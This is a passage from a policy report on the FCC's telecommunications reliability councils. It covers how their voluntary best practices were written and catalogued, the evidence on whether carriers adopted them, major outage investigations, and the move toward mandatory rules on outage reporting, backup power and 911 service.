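| Ransomware and prolonged intrusions by skilled attackers | Ericsson; Verizon |

Marinho, who edited the SS7 report, co-chairs the group on SIM farms. The ethics rules are tighter than those GAO described in 2004. The FCC's general counsel reviews every member, and all members must disclose their connections to companies the FCC regulates. Members who serve as individual experts must also file financial disclosures and may not be registered lobbyists, but the list identifies only one member as an individual expert.

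The council held its first meeting on June 23, 2026. The FCC (2026) scheduled the second for September 23, a quarter of the way through the council's two-year term. The co-chairs were to present their groups' members and plans at that meeting.

Each council still depends on the FCC's decision to renew it. H.R. 1717, the Communications Security Act, would require the agency to maintain a council permanently. The House passed the bill 380 to 33 in July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *House Backs Permanent FCC Council on Network Security* (2025) reported. In the debate, supporters cited Salt Typhoon, an attack on American communications networks that public reports attributed to China.

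Under the bill, the FCC chairman would still appoint members for two-year terms, but could not choose anyone from an organization the chairman had publicly declared "not trusted". The council would have to report every two years. PolicySoup's *H.R. 1717 (119th) Bill Overview* still showed the bill before the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

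## How a best practice was written and catalogued

The councils' main product is a catalogue of best practices, which began with the first council's report in 1993. By the end of 2005 the councils had written more than 800 practices, and CSRIC has added more than 200 since 2007, according to the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), which runs a searchable copy of the catalogue.

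Some of the growth came when the FCC gave a council a new subject. NRIC added 151 cybersecurity practices in 2003, and two groups working on wireless networks and public data networks, such as the internet, added 96 more in 2005. If the councils kept them all, these practices made up about 30 percent of the 2005 total.

### From an outage to a draft

Some new practices come from outage reports. ATIS sponsors the Network Reliability Steering Committee (NRSC), a group of industry advisers that studies these reports to find the root causes of failures. In an annual report from around 2000, ATIS found that outages due to procedural errors, in which staff do a task wrongly or skip a step, were becoming 8 percent more frequent each year. ATIS also repeated a warning that more and more incidents came from companies' failure to apply existing practices. Writing another practice would do little to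 prevent incidents like the one in Lower Manhattan in 1991, when AT&T's staff already had the right instructions.

In 2016 the committee studied a rise in outages from cut fiber cables. It found no clear cause but recommended several ways to reduce the damage. It also examined a general rise in reportable outages in 2015 and 2016. ATIS reported that this second study led to no specific action beyond "increased vigilance".

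The other main source is gap analysis, in which a group lists what users need or what could go wrong and compares the list with the existing catalogue. NRIC VI's *Homeland Security Public Safety (Focus Group 1C) Final Report* (2003) describes a group that the FCC had asked how commercial networks could better serve police, fire and ambulance crews in an emergency. The group received 229 responses to a survey of public safety workers and interviewed some of the respondents. It then compared the needs it had heard about with existing practices. It confirmed or revised the practices that covered a need and drafted recommendations for needs that none covered. The group held 22 meetings between April 2002 and February 2003, which took more than 2,200 hours of participants' time, and its subcommittees spent about 500 hours more.

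The records of the next council show part of how one practice developed. It says that network operators and property managers "should consider" agreeing in advance with the local power company on whom to call in an outage and how to find out when the power will be back. Carriers want to know this because mobile phone sites need electricity. The practice probably came out of a workshop on power that the council's wireless group held in November 2004 with 46 experts from telecommunications companies, electric utilities, government and universities. The group's eight task groups, one of them on power, considered 285 concerns about wireless networks. In the autumn of 2005 the group asked the full council to adopt 51 new practices and 22 revisions. NRIC VII's *Focus Group 3 Final Report* (2005) includes the practice on power companies among its samples.

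The work was slow, even though most engineers would accept the resulting sentence at once. The wireless group and its sister group on public data networks spent about 4,900 participant hours in workshops and on conference calls, and wrote or revised 137 practices. That is roughly 36 hours per practice, not counting the task groups' own meetings. Much of the value may have come from the discussion, since NRIC VII described the process as a "safe" place for companies to send experts to compare their approaches openly. These meetings gave engineers from different companies the kind of contact that Bell Atlantic and Pacific Bell had lacked in 1991.

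### The drafting rules

ATIS publishes guidelines for anyone who writes a practice. The practice must have worked somewhere already, so that it is more than "just a good idea". This keeps out untested proposals, but a new kind of attack may have no matching practice until some company has tried a defense.

A practice must also address a class of problems, not a single incident. For example, the typing error that brought down DSC's signaling equipment in 1991 would justify a practice on testing small software changes, but not one on the specific wrong digits. Each practice should contain only one idea, so that a company can accept one piece of advice and reject the next. No practice may endorse a commercial product, which is important when equipment makers help write the text.

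The drafters have to reach a consensus among experts and then confirm the result with a broad set of interested parties. Consensus gives some protection against bad advice. It probably also favors mild wording, because softening a sentence is often the easiest way to satisfy someone who objects.

Every practice takes the form "who should what". The "who" may be a service provider, network operator, equipment supplier, property manager, government body or public safety agency. The "what" is the advice, which drafters may qualify with a word such as "consider". Under two further guidelines, nobody should assume that a practice suits every situation or type of company, and drafters should not imply that anyone must follow it.

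### Numbers, labels and priorities

Each practice a council adopts gets a three-part number. In the invented example 7-6-5123, the 7 stands for the current or most recent council, here NRIC VII, and the 6 stands for the council that last edited the text. The last four digits are unique to the practice, and the first of them roughly indicates its subject: 5 for physical security, 8 for cybersecurity, 1 for disaster recovery and 3 for public safety. These categories overlap, because the digits 0 to 4 also cover general network reliability.

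A large gap between the first two numbers means no council has edited the practice for some time. It may still be good advice, or people may have forgotten it. Councils do return to old entries. NRIC VII's two groups revised 41 practices while writing their 96 new ones, and CSRIC IV, which began in 2013, assigned one of its working groups to update older practices.

ATIS also revises some of the advice between councils. In 2009 its committee compiled a checklist of practices for a pandemic. The committee added to the list after the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, then reorganized and extended it for COVID-19 in 2020.

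The FCC's *CSRIC Best Practices*, an open dataset dated December 2022, comes with a tool for searching by number, keyword, network type, industry role and priority. NRIC VI sorted networks into wireline, wireless, satellite, cable and internet, and it defined three main roles. A service provider sells services to users, a network operator builds and maintains the network, and an equipment supplier sells hardware, software or services to the other two. One company can be both a provider and an operator, but some providers sell service over networks they don't own.

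There are three priority levels, and a practice needs to meet only one of a level's tests to qualify:

- **Critical** practices include those that would greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophic failure, shorten a serious outage or stop a failure from spreading to other areas. A practice also qualifies if it affects vital networks, such as SS7 signaling, whatever their size or design.
- **Highly important** practices include those that help emergency calls get through with the caller's information or help operators notice trouble sooner. This level also takes in practices that have improved reliability but may not suit every company.
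- **Important** practices cover other sound maintenance, along with common-sense measures that companies generally adopt anyway.

The levels rank practices by what is at stake, not by how precisely they are worded, so a critical practice may still be too vague to check.

### Could an outsider tell?

Every practice uses "should", so the practices differ in the words around it. The table compares three of NRIC VII's samples with the advice on testing generators that came up in the FCC's 2013 rulemaking on 911.

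| Practice | Could an outsider tell whether a company had followed it? |
|---|---|
| Operators and property managers "should consider" arranging contacts and information with local power companies in advance. | Hardly. A company that thought about it and did nothing has followed it. |
| Equipment suppliers "should design outdoor equipment" to work in "expected environmental conditions", such as weather and earthquakes. | In part. An engineer could test the equipment, but would first have to decide which conditions to expect. |
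| Operators and local municipalities "should cooperate on zoning issues" that affect reliability, such as noise from backup generators. | Only in extreme cases. Records would show whether the two sides had met, but not whether either had cooperated enough. |
| Companies should run each generator for an hour a month and for five hours once a year. | Yes, from the generator's log. |

Without the word "consider", the first practice would be easy to check, because an inspector could ask for the list of contacts and call one of the numbers. The second would be harder to make checkable. Somebody would have to choose a temperature range, a wind speed and an earthquake strength, and the right choices for Alaska would be wasteful in Florida. A regulator could set these limits by region, or let each supplier declare its own and then test the equipment against them.

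The zoning practice would make a poor rule however it was worded, because it depends on two parties with different interests. If the town refuses permission for a generator, the operator may have done everything it could. The practice may still be useful as advice. In June 2005, the wireless group brought together 26 people from the industry, city government and elsewhere for three days to discuss what wireless companies and municipalities needed from each other. A reminder to talk to each other is a reasonable product of such a meeting.

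The generator practice is close to a rule because it specifies what to do, for how long and how often. A company might have a good reason to test differently, but an inspector could at least establish what it had done.

### The industry's case against compulsion

ATIS has long opposed turning the catalogue into law. In a filing on the FCC's outage reporting rules, ATIS (2004) argued that the industry should develop best practices voluntarily. On the website where it publishes the catalogue, ATIS describes mandatory use as inconsistent with the practices' intent. ATIS has an interest in the outcome, since *NRSC*, its web page about its reliability committee, lists helping to "minimize the number of agency rule-makings and mandates" among the committee's services. This interest doesn't make ATIS's arguments wrong, but it is a reason to examine them closely.

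ATIS argues that it would be very impractical, if not impossible, to decide which practices every company should have to follow. This is surely right for the whole catalogue. The first council said that not every recommendation would suit every company, and expected only that the practices would improve reliability "taken as a whole". But a regulator can pick a few practices and apply them to the companies they fit, and the catalogue's labels for network type and role would help it choose. The FCC did roughly this in its 2013 rule on 911, whose backup-power terms covered only some central offices and allowed for alternatives.

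The first council's position also makes voluntary use hard to judge. If a company may reasonably skip any single practice, no single omission shows that it has neglected its network. Someone would have to look at everything the company does and decide whether it is enough. The councils tried to find out through surveys of adoption, which the next section covers.

ATIS's second argument is that a mandate would interfere with companies' control over their prices and business models, and might affect which companies could take part in the industry. The concern is most serious for small carriers, which have fewer customers to share the cost of a generator or an engineer. NRIC VI's public safety group also warned that most improvements cost money and that the customer, usually a government agency, ends up paying.

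A practice costs as much to follow when it is voluntary as when it is required. Keeping it voluntary leaves the decision to the carrier, which does not suffer all the harm from a failed emergency call. The case for a mandate is weakest for the common-sense measures in the lowest priority level. If companies generally adopt those anyway, a mandate would add mostly paperwork.

ATIS argues more convincingly that voluntary practices let old and new equipment exist side by side. Some evidence supports this. ATIS revised its pandemic checklist within months of the arrival of COVID-19, while the FCC took more than eleven years to propose updating its 911 rule for internet-based systems. The argument is strongest against rules that specify equipment. A rule that requires a certain number of hours of backup power goes out of date more slowly, because the carrier can choose between batteries and a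 generator and switch later.

Experts write the practices as volunteers, and NRIC VI's public safety group warned that attempts to impose them as regulations might make the industry less willing to cooperate. Two years later, in a note on participation in its wireless and data groups, NRIC VII reported that interest had "waned at the end" and that members had voiced concerns about regulation. It did not attribute the loss of interest to those concerns, and groups that have met for many months often lose members anyway.

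Later events suggest the danger was smaller than the 2003 group feared. The FCC turned several practices on 911 service into certification requirements in 2013, and companies still joined the councils that followed. They had good reason to, since a company that stays away loses its say in what the council recommends and may end up with a rule it likes less.

Fear of regulation could still affect what volunteers are willing to write. An engineer who expects the FCC to enforce a sentence has a reason to add the word "consider" to it, and ATIS's guideline against wording that implies a duty encourages the same caution. Vague practices are therefore weak evidence that reliability is too complicated for rules. Some subjects are too complicated, as the zoning example shows, but in other cases the drafters had reasons to be less exact than they could have been.

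## Measuring whether carriers adopted the practices

The public catalogue lists more than a thousand practices but not the carriers that follow them, so evidence of adoption has to come from carrier surveys, an industry committee's tracking of outages, and FCC investigations of some of the worst failures. An independent audit of a carrier's equipment and records would be more direct, but the voluntary system does not require one.

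Adoption can also be partial. A carrier may follow a practice in some regions but not others, or write it into a manual that its staff ignore when they are busy. In 1995 one mobile company returned a council questionnaire blank because its network monitoring methods differed by area, so neither "yes" nor "no" would have been accurate.

### The councils' surveys

By 1996 carriers had answered a survey on which of the first council's practices they had adopted, how fully they had implemented them and whether they considered them cost-effective, according to Scoggin (1996), in *On another topic ... :-)*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. Scoggin, who worked for an electric utility that was starting its own carrier operations, did not give the results and was still trying to get the FCC's report on them.

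The response to another of the second council's questionnaires is better documented. In April 1995 the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team asked companies how they monitored their networks, analyzed failures and told customers about them. The replies show which companies were willing to answer a council's questions, although the team did not ask about the catalogued practices. The council approached the largest companies, which served over 90 percent of subscribers in each part of the industry, and only three refused to name a contact.

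| Type of company | Named a contact | Completed the questionnaire | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local carriers, including one competitive access provider | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| Long-distance carriers | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Satellite companies | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Wireless companies | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Cable companies | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Total | 55 | 39 | 71% |

The council got this many replies only by extending the deadline from the end of April to the end of August. Nearly all the local and long-distance carriers replied, and they were also the only companies that shared information about outages with the rest of the industry. In a survey, the council was therefore likely to hear most from the companies already most involved in its work.

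Bellcore, a research company that the regional telephone companies jointly owned, collected the data for all the Network Reliability Council's groups under a nondisclosure agreement and removed references to individual companies before passing on the results. The council's *Data Request Questionnaires*, which asked for details of outages in 1993 and 1994, came with a letter promising that the council's team would see the data "on an industry basis and not by company".

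The promise probably led more companies to reply, and to reply more frankly. But pooled answers can't show whether companies that followed a practice had fewer of the failures it was meant to prevent. That comparison would have been much better evidence than a count of companies that said they followed the practice.

Later councils had trouble reaching newer kinds of companies. In NANOG's *Survey* (1999), a member of a council subcommittee asked internet providers on an open mailing list to describe the outage data they collected. An open request can reach more companies, but nobody can calculate a response rate without knowing how many companies could have replied.

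NRIC VI was surveying companies' practices in the autumn of 2002, while it prepared its advice on terrorism. *Network Council to Urge New Practices* (Carlson 2002) reported that Julia Allen of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute thought adoption needed the most work. Allen said experts already knew which measures to recommend, but not how to get people to carry them out. The following March, the FCC's news release *Homeland Security* described many of the council's 200 or more proposed practices as already in use. This is to be expected, because the council took its practices from procedures that operators already had in place, and it does not show how many other operators used them. The 229 responses to the council's public safety survey do not show this either, because they came from the networks' users and not from carriers.

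The FCC told the next council to survey wireless companies and internet data providers about how effective the practices were. NRIC VII reported a 52 percent increase in respondents to its effectiveness survey, but the scale on its chart ends at 40, which suggests only a few dozen replies. That many could cover most of the customers in an industry with a few very large companies, but they could not represent its many small ones.

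For emergency communications, the same council's working group rated the practices itself. It found 58 practices on 911 and public safety through keyword searches (NRIC, *Effectiveness of Best Practices for Emergency Communications*, 2005). Subgroups judged how widely carriers used each practice, how much it helped and whether it was feasible for the cost. The full group then rated each one as effective, effective but in need of changes, or no longer effective. The experts may well have judged the practices correctly, but these ratings combine how well a practice works with how widely carriers use it. A practice that works well at the few carriers that follow it could get the same rating as one that every carrier follows.

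### What a response rate does to the answer

Suppose a council surveys 100 carriers about a practice. Fifty reply, and 45 of them, or 90 percent, say they follow it. If all 50 answered truthfully, adoption among the 100 carriers is somewhere between 45 and 95 percent, because anywhere from none to all of the carriers that did not reply might follow the practice.

If a share *r* of carriers reply and a share *p* of those report the practice, true adoption lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is 1 − *r*, so it depends only on the response rate. At the 71 percent response rate of 1995, the range would be 29 percentage points wide. For the cable companies, it would be 78 points wide out of a possible 100.

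The true adoption rate in the example is probably below 90 percent, because carriers that neglected the practice have less reason to reply. It may not be far below, since some carriers don't reply only because they lack the staff for paperwork. Wrong answers widen the range further. If one in ten of the carriers that said yes was mistaken or exaggerating, the lower limit falls from 45 percent to about 40.

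Counting customers instead of carriers can narrow the range of possible adoption rates. Suppose the 50 carriers that replied serve 90 percent of all customers, and those reporting the practice serve 90 percent of that group. Then between 81 and 91 percent of customers have a carrier that says it follows the practice. The second council approached the largest companies, which was a sensible way to learn about the typical customer but a poor way to learn about rural areas, where small carriers often provide the service.

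### Trends in outages

ATIS's Network Reliability Steering Committee has tracked outages instead of adoption. *The Role of Best Practices in Protecting the Public Communications Infrastructure* (Rauscher, 2003) gives the committee's quarterly counts of outages that carriers had to report to the FCC, which ranged from 28 to 55 between 1993 and 2001. The committee classed each quarter as green, yellow or red to distinguish unusual counts from ordinary variation. Rauscher, the committee's vice chair, also compared outage reports with the growth in telephone lines and calls, which is a fair adjustment because a larger network has more parts that can fail.

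Total outage counts can hide problems in one part of the network. In October 2001, *ATIS report SS7/CCS outages continue to increase* (Donelan, 2001) relayed the committee's finding of 40 signaling outages in the previous four quarters, more than in any earlier four-quarter period. Procedural error was the main root cause. Power failures at central offices had also reached a four-quarter high of 26, while outages from damaged cables had fallen.

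For 2003, ATIS reported the fewest outages since the count began and the lowest total on an index that also accounted for their duration. But the median score per outage was rising, which meant the typical outage was becoming more serious.

Comparison became harder in 2005, when the FCC extended its reporting rule to wireless, satellite, paging and cable telephone companies. It also adopted a threshold of 900,000 user-minutes, which an outage reaches if 30,000 users lose service for 30 minutes. The number of reports rose substantially because the rule covered more events. The FCC also began to keep the reports confidential, so the committee had to rely on data its members volunteered, as ATIS's *Network Reliability Steering Committee 2008-2009 Biennial Report* (2010) explains.

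One of the committee's studies from this period shows that a trend in outage reports may explain little. Eight carriers and an equipment supplier examined failures of DS3 circuits, high-capacity lines that can each carry 672 calls. Reported outages grew by 3.2 percent a month from January 2005 to October 2007, which would nearly triple the number over that period if the growth compounded. About 17 percent of the reports concerned a failure in a neighboring company's network, which that company might also have reported. Within the main categories of cause, carriers had entered the specific cause as "other" 70 percent of the time. The committee recommended better cause codes and a way to flag duplicates, along with practices for handling cables and keeping spare parts.

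Even with perfect records, the trends could not isolate the effect of the practices, because too much else was changing. Signaling outages could have risen in 2001 because staff ignored the practices, because carriers were connecting more equipment, or because they had laid off experienced technicians. The low count in 2003 could reflect wider adoption, but it also followed a slump in which carriers cut their investment and so may have made fewer of the network changes that can cause outages.

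The effect of the committee's advice is also hard to measure because the committee tends to study a type of outage after an unusually bad period. Such peaks are usually due partly to bad luck, so the next count is likely to be lower whether or not anyone follows the advice. A better test would compare similar carriers before and after some of them adopted a practice, which would require records of each company's practices and outages.

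### Three investigations

Since 1994, carriers have had to consider in their final report on a large outage how best practices might have prevented or limited it. The FCC also investigates some major failures itself. After a derecho (a violent windstorm) in 2012, for example, it concluded that best practices and sound engineering could have prevented or reduced many of the failures of 911 service.

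In December 2018, a faulty module in Denver generated four malformed packets, and equipment across CenturyLink's fiber network kept copying and forwarding them until they crowded out the messages that controlled the network. A small fault had also produced a flood of useless messages in the signaling failures of 1991. The CenturyLink outage lasted about 37 hours. In its 2019 report, the FCC estimated that the outage affected up to 22 million customers in 39 states and that at least 886 calls to 911 did not get through. The packets had spread over a management channel that CenturyLink had left on but did not plan to use. A best practice recommends disabling unused features, and the FCC's staff thought that following it could have prevented the outage. Better filters and alarms could have limited it.

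When a fiber link leased by T-Mobile failed in June 2020, an error in the routing settings kept traffic from moving to the backup path as intended. Disconnected phones repeatedly tried to register, and a dormant software flaw helped the resulting congestion spread across the country. The outage lasted more than 12 hours. FCC staff estimated that at least 41 percent of calls on T-Mobile's network failed, including more than 23,000 to 911. They found that T-Mobile had not followed several established practices that might have prevented the outage or reduced its effects. In 2017, the FCC had reminded carriers of practices on checking backup routes and verifying network changes, both closely relevant to this failure.

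In February 2024, an AT&T Mobility employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the live network, which triggered a protective response that disconnected every device. The outage lasted at least 12 hours and affected all 50 states. In its report that July, the FCC counted more than 92 million blocked voice calls and more than 25,000 failed calls to 911. AT&T's staff had not followed the company's procedures, nobody had reviewed the work, and testing had missed the error.

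The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024) lists six practices that could have prevented or limited the AT&T outage. They include testing changes in a laboratory first, checking complex settings before and after applying them, and having a written plan for reversing a change. All six had existed for "almost a decade or more".

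Operators following the practice on laboratory testing need only "consider" such testing, but FCC staff did not read the practice so literally. They asked whether testing would have caught the error. That question is more useful after an outage, but it gives carriers little guidance beforehand on how much testing is enough.

Investigations are the strongest evidence available on whether a particular company followed a particular practice, because officials can reconstruct events and compare them with the advice. They are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because investigators do not study the carriers that skipped the same test and had no outage, or the failures that testing prevented. The catalogue also contains more than a thousand practices, so after almost any failure investigators can find one that applies. A finding that a company did not follow a practice is more persuasive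 when the practice is specific and addresses the direct cause, as the advice to disable unused features did at CenturyLink.

AT&T's failure also shows that a survey can record a practice as adopted even when the company doesn't follow it. AT&T had written procedures for network changes and could truthfully have reported adopting practices on the subject, but it did not follow those procedures on the night of the outage. It had also failed to follow its own procedures in its 1991 New York power failure.

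### The reminder notices

The FCC has usually responded to such findings by publicizing the advice again. In July 2017, after several 911 service failures unrelated to weather, FCC staff concluded that carriers could probably have prevented most of them by following certain practices. A law firm's summary, *FCC (Again) Takes to Bully Pulpit to Urge Network Reliability "Best Practices"* (2017), lists seven voluntary practices from the notice, among them training staff, limiting access to the network, verifying changes and auditing backup routes. FCC staff added five suggestions of their own, also voluntary, such as software that warns an operator when a change could affect a large number of calls.

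That October the FCC sent a similar reminder to small and rural carriers. Its staff had reviewed five years of these carriers' outage reports and identified the 23 practices the carriers most often said might have helped. Such a statement is more believable than a survey answer because it is an admission against the carrier's interest. This evidence also has gaps, since it covers only carriers that had a reportable outage and were candid about the cause.

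The November 2024 notice repeated the advice on verifying changes. Another failure showed that, after seven years of publicity, one of the country's largest mobile companies still did not reliably take a basic precaution. It does not prove that the 2017 reminder had no effect, since other carriers may have acted on it and avoided outages. The FCC again encouraged carriers to use the practices "where appropriate" and did not ask them to report whether they had.

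The FCC has occasionally asked carriers about their use of industry best practices. RCR Wireless reported that the agency did so in letters to seven wireless carriers about their response to disasters in 2017 and 2018. Such letters avoid the problem of pooling because the FCC knows which company gave which answer, but the companies are still describing their own practices.

### Widely used, or impossible to check?

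The industry considers this record a success. Large failures are rare compared with the number of completed calls, and carriers have told the FCC that they already follow most of the practices it has considered requiring. Rauscher concluded that the practices work when companies implement them and that each company's own experts should decide which to use. The steering committee wrote in 2010 that it still believed the American network was the most reliable in the world, though its report did not compare outage rates across countries.

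Much of this is plausible, since carriers lose money when their networks fail and many practices describe things that competent engineers would do anyway. But high reliability does not prove high adoption, because spare capacity and better equipment also prevent outages, and a carrier can skip a precaution for years before the lack of it matters.

Skeptics can reply that outsiders cannot test whether carriers adopted the practices. The surveys hid companies' names, and the FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential. According to ATIS, staff from Verizon and AT&T co-chair the steering committee's group on best practices, so the people who maintain the advice work for companies that are supposed to follow it. They have valuable expertise but are not independent auditors. The evidence fits either widespread adoption with occasional lapses or considerable neglect among the smaller companies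 that surveys rarely reached.

Some practices would be fairly simple to audit. To check the advice on testing, an inspector could pick 50 recent network changes at random from a carrier's log and look for a test record for each. If all 50 had one, the inspector could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 6 percent of the carrier's changes lacked a record. The inspector would also need to read some of the records, since a form can be complete even if the test was poor. The audit would not require making sensitive network details public, but the carrier would have to open its logs to the inspector, which it has no duty to do when the practices are voluntary.

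## When voluntary practices became rules, 1992 to 2022

Between 1992 and 2022 the FCC adopted rules on five subjects where it had relied on voluntary action. Two of the rules only required carriers to report information. The other three concerned how carriers ran or protected their networks, and one of those never took effect.

### Explaining an outage, 1994

Voluntary action had not failed before the first of these rules. In 1992 the Network Reliability Council recommended lowering the threshold for outage reports to 30,000 customers. It also wanted reports of outages at places such as major airports and 911 centers. Carriers voluntarily began reporting at the lower threshold on June 1, 1992, according to the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team.

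In July 1994 the FCC made the arrangement compulsory and required carriers reporting an outage to list the relevant best practices from the council's 1993 report and evaluate how effective they were. According to the FCC's *Telephone Service Outage Reporting Requirements Strengthened* (1994), the requirement was meant to show the agency whether carriers were following the practices and whether the practices reduced outages. It was also meant to ensure that carriers knew what the practices were.

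The rule did not make any of the practices binding. A carrier broke no rule by reporting that it had ignored a practice, or even that the practice would have prevented the outage, as long as it explained itself.

Outage reports helped the people who wrote the practices. When the reports showed that damaged cables were causing more outages, an industry team added 29 practices to the existing 26 on cable damage. Another team wrote 26 practices on procedural errors, according to the FCC's *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004).

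### Outage reports from wireless carriers, 2004

The 1994 rule did not cover wireless or satellite companies. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team encouraged mobile carriers to set up a forum for sharing outage information, like the one local and long-distance carriers used. Between 1999 and 2003, the FCC had its councils organize trials of voluntary reporting.

Fewer than three dozen companies enrolled, and few were active throughout. In NRIC VI's trial, the organizers asked 28 companies to report their outages each month or confirm that they had none. On average, 17.5 companies (63 percent) did so. Participation reached 82 percent in the third quarter of 2003 and fell to 69 percent in the fourth.

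Most of the reports that did arrive left critical fields blank. Companies also did not have to say whether an outage involved wireless or satellite service, so nobody could judge the reliability of either. The eCommerce and Telecommunications Users Group, which represented business customers, called the trial a failure for these reasons. The FCC knew of no new or revised wireless practice from the trials.

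The FCC attributed the trials' poor results largely to incentives, agreeing with New York City and two associations representing local governments. A company that reports an outage pays for the paperwork and risks bad publicity, while the benefit of better information goes mostly to others. Each company therefore does best if the others report and it does not. Fear of publicity probably explains only part of the problem, because the carriers had designed the trials to keep their reports confidential. The cost of reporting and the lack of any penalty for not reporting would have been enough to discourage many of them.

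The industry wanted another chance, and ATIS urged the FCC to recognize its voluntary efforts, which now included a new Industry-Led Outage Reporting Initiative. ATIS listed 53 participants in the initiative and two related committees. The FCC counted only 33 communications providers among them, less than 1 percent of the 4,748 interstate carriers. This comparison was somewhat unfair because a few large companies can serve most customers, but ATIS had not said which of the 33 filed reports or how complete the reports were.

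Some companies said the FCC already had access to the initiative's reports. The FCC replied that it had received none and that the organizers had asked an FCC employee to leave a meeting. One commissioner, however, called the initiative "certainly a good start" in a separate statement.

The attacks of September 11, 2001, had made the missing information more important. Emergency workers relied on mobile phones and pagers that day, and some used messengers when these failed. The Department of Homeland Security told the FCC that it could accept voluntary reporting only with an "absolute commitment" from every carrier. The FCC found no evidence of such a commitment and adopted mandatory reporting in August 2004.

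The rule resembled what the industry had offered. CTIA said the information in its members' voluntary reports closely matched what the FCC proposed to collect. The main difference was that companies could no longer decline to report. The FCC also kept the reports confidential, which carriers had presented as an advantage of a voluntary system. As a result, the public lost access to the reports of local and long-distance carriers, which had been open since the early 1990s.

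### Backup power after Hurricane Katrina

A council practice that NRIC VII last edited in 2004 or 2005 recommends backup power for all critical facilities but does not say how many hours it should last. After Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, the FCC appointed an independent panel to study the damage to communications. The panel found that power failures had contributed to the collapse of mobile service, according to Computerwoche's *White House rejects cell tower backup power plan*.

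On May 31, 2007, the FCC (2007) adopted a backup power rule, this time specifying how long the power had to last. Carriers needed 24 hours of backup power for central office equipment and eight hours for cell sites and some other remote equipment. The rule exempted small local carriers and regional wireless companies with no more than 500,000 subscribers.

CTIA asked the FCC to suspend the backup-power rule ten days before it was due to take effect. The agency postponed the rule and exempted some cell sites, but kept the general requirement. CTIA then sued in November. Companies predicted that compliance could cost hundreds of millions of dollars (RCR Wireless News, *CTIA files suit against backup-power requirements*, 2007). The country had about 200,000 cell sites, so the average would be roughly $1,000 to $5,000 per site. Costs would vary widely, because some sites already had enough backup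 power and others had no room for it.

In HeraldNet's *FCC, cell companies clash over rules on towers' backup power*, T-Mobile's Miles Schreiner said that eight hours of power at a busy site could require 1,500 pounds or more of batteries, and that many urban sites were on rooftops that could not hold the weight. The FCC answered that the benefits in an emergency justified even significant spending. Verizon Wireless, which had a history of installing generators and batteries, did not join the lawsuit. This suggests that a company that had planned for backup power could meet much of the standard, though Verizon also had less to lose from a rule that would cost its rivals more.

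The court suspended the rule in February 2008, and the White House budget office rejected it later that year for lack of public comment. The court vacated the rule in July 2009, after the FCC said it would write a revised version. When the FCC next required backup power, in 2013, it left out cell sites.

One part of the 2007 order survived. It led to the reports on 911 networks that the FCC collected in 2009 and found too general.

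### The derecho of June 2012

On June 29, 2012, a derecho crossed the Midwest and reached the Mid-Atlantic states with almost no warning. Twenty-two people died, and more than 3.7 million customers lost electricity. According to the FCC's *Impact of the June 2012 Derecho on Communications Networks and Services* (2013), 77 emergency call centers serving more than 3.6 million people in six states lost at least some of their connections. Seventeen centers lost service completely, leaving more than 2 million people unable to reach 911. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the outage lasted seven hours and about 1,900 emergency calls did not get through.

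The wind did not directly cause most of these failures. FCC staff concluded that carriers would have avoided most of the problems by following best practices and other available guidance. One neglected practice was to periodically audit circuit diversity, which means sending calls over separate routes so that a single break cannot stop them all. Audits are needed because carriers often rearrange circuits for ordinary business reasons and can put two supposedly separate circuits on the same route without noticing. An audit could have revealed the weak points that cut off Fairfax County, but Verizon did not fully know the routes of its critical circuits until well after they had failed.

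Carriers had also neglected backup power. CBS News (2013) reported that a Verizon generator in Arlington County had not been tested since 2011, although the company's own procedures required monthly tests. The links that carried alarms to carriers' control centers failed too, so engineers could not see what had broken. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *SCC Staff Issues Final Report on 911 Service Outages* (2013) described the outage in Northern Virginia as avoidable and attributed it to Verizon's failure to maintain its central offices.

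The storm also allowed a rare comparison between carriers that had followed voluntary recommendations and carriers that had not. During earlier surges in 911 calls, equipment had mistakenly taken working trunks out of service, and in 2011 ATIS published recommendations for preventing this. Two carriers that had followed only some of the recommendations, or none, had trouble with these trunks during the derecho, and service suffered at three call centers. The FCC's 2013 order reported that carriers that had followed all of them did better. The sample is tiny and the carriers' networks differed, but the councils' surveys had never provided such a comparison.

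In March 2010, FCC staff publicly reminded carriers of the best practices on circuit diversity, after outage reports showed failures that carriers could have avoided "at little expense". The staff issued another reminder on June 6, 2012, 23 days before the storm.

Between the two reminders, the FCC had asked carriers how well prepared they were for emergencies. Verizon said its networks had "significant redundancy", and the trade association US Telecom said its members had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on disaster recovery. Both wanted the FCC to continue relying on voluntary practices. Their statements may well have been true of the networks as a whole, but 911 service in a particular county depended on a few circuits and generators.

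### Certification with alternatives

In December 2013 the FCC concluded that voluntary practices alone had not worked well enough for 911 service. Carriers could ignore them, and some had done so. The vote was three to two, with Commissioners Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly dissenting.

AT&T had argued that the storm revealed no general flaw that called for industry-wide rules. The FCC replied that carriers had filed nearly 6,000 reports of 911 outages since 2004, and that 81 percent of the outages had occurred outside the six affected states. It saw no sign that the region had more than its share, but the six states had 19 percent of the outages and only about 14 percent of the country's population. The storm itself probably explains some of the difference. The FCC's main point still holds, because most of the outages happened elsewhere.

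The new rule required companies that deliver 911 calls to take reasonable measures in three areas: circuit diversity, backup power and network monitoring. Each year a company has to certify what it has done, and for each item it can answer in one of three ways:

- It follows the practice listed in the rule. The FCC then treats it as compliant unless evidence emerges that the answer was wrong.
- It uses an alternative. It must describe the alternative for each place concerned and explain why it is good enough.
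- The item does not apply to its network, and it explains why.

If a company uses an alternative, FCC staff conduct a closer review and try to settle any problem with the company before they use their power to order repairs.

Certification falls between advice and a fixed standard. Under purely voluntary practices, a carrier could skip an audit and say nothing. A fixed standard might have put the carrier serving a remote Alaskan town with only one cable route in breach, however careful the carrier was. Certification requires an annual audit but leaves the remedy flexible. If a second route is impractical, the carrier can explain why and spread its circuits across different equipment on the same route.

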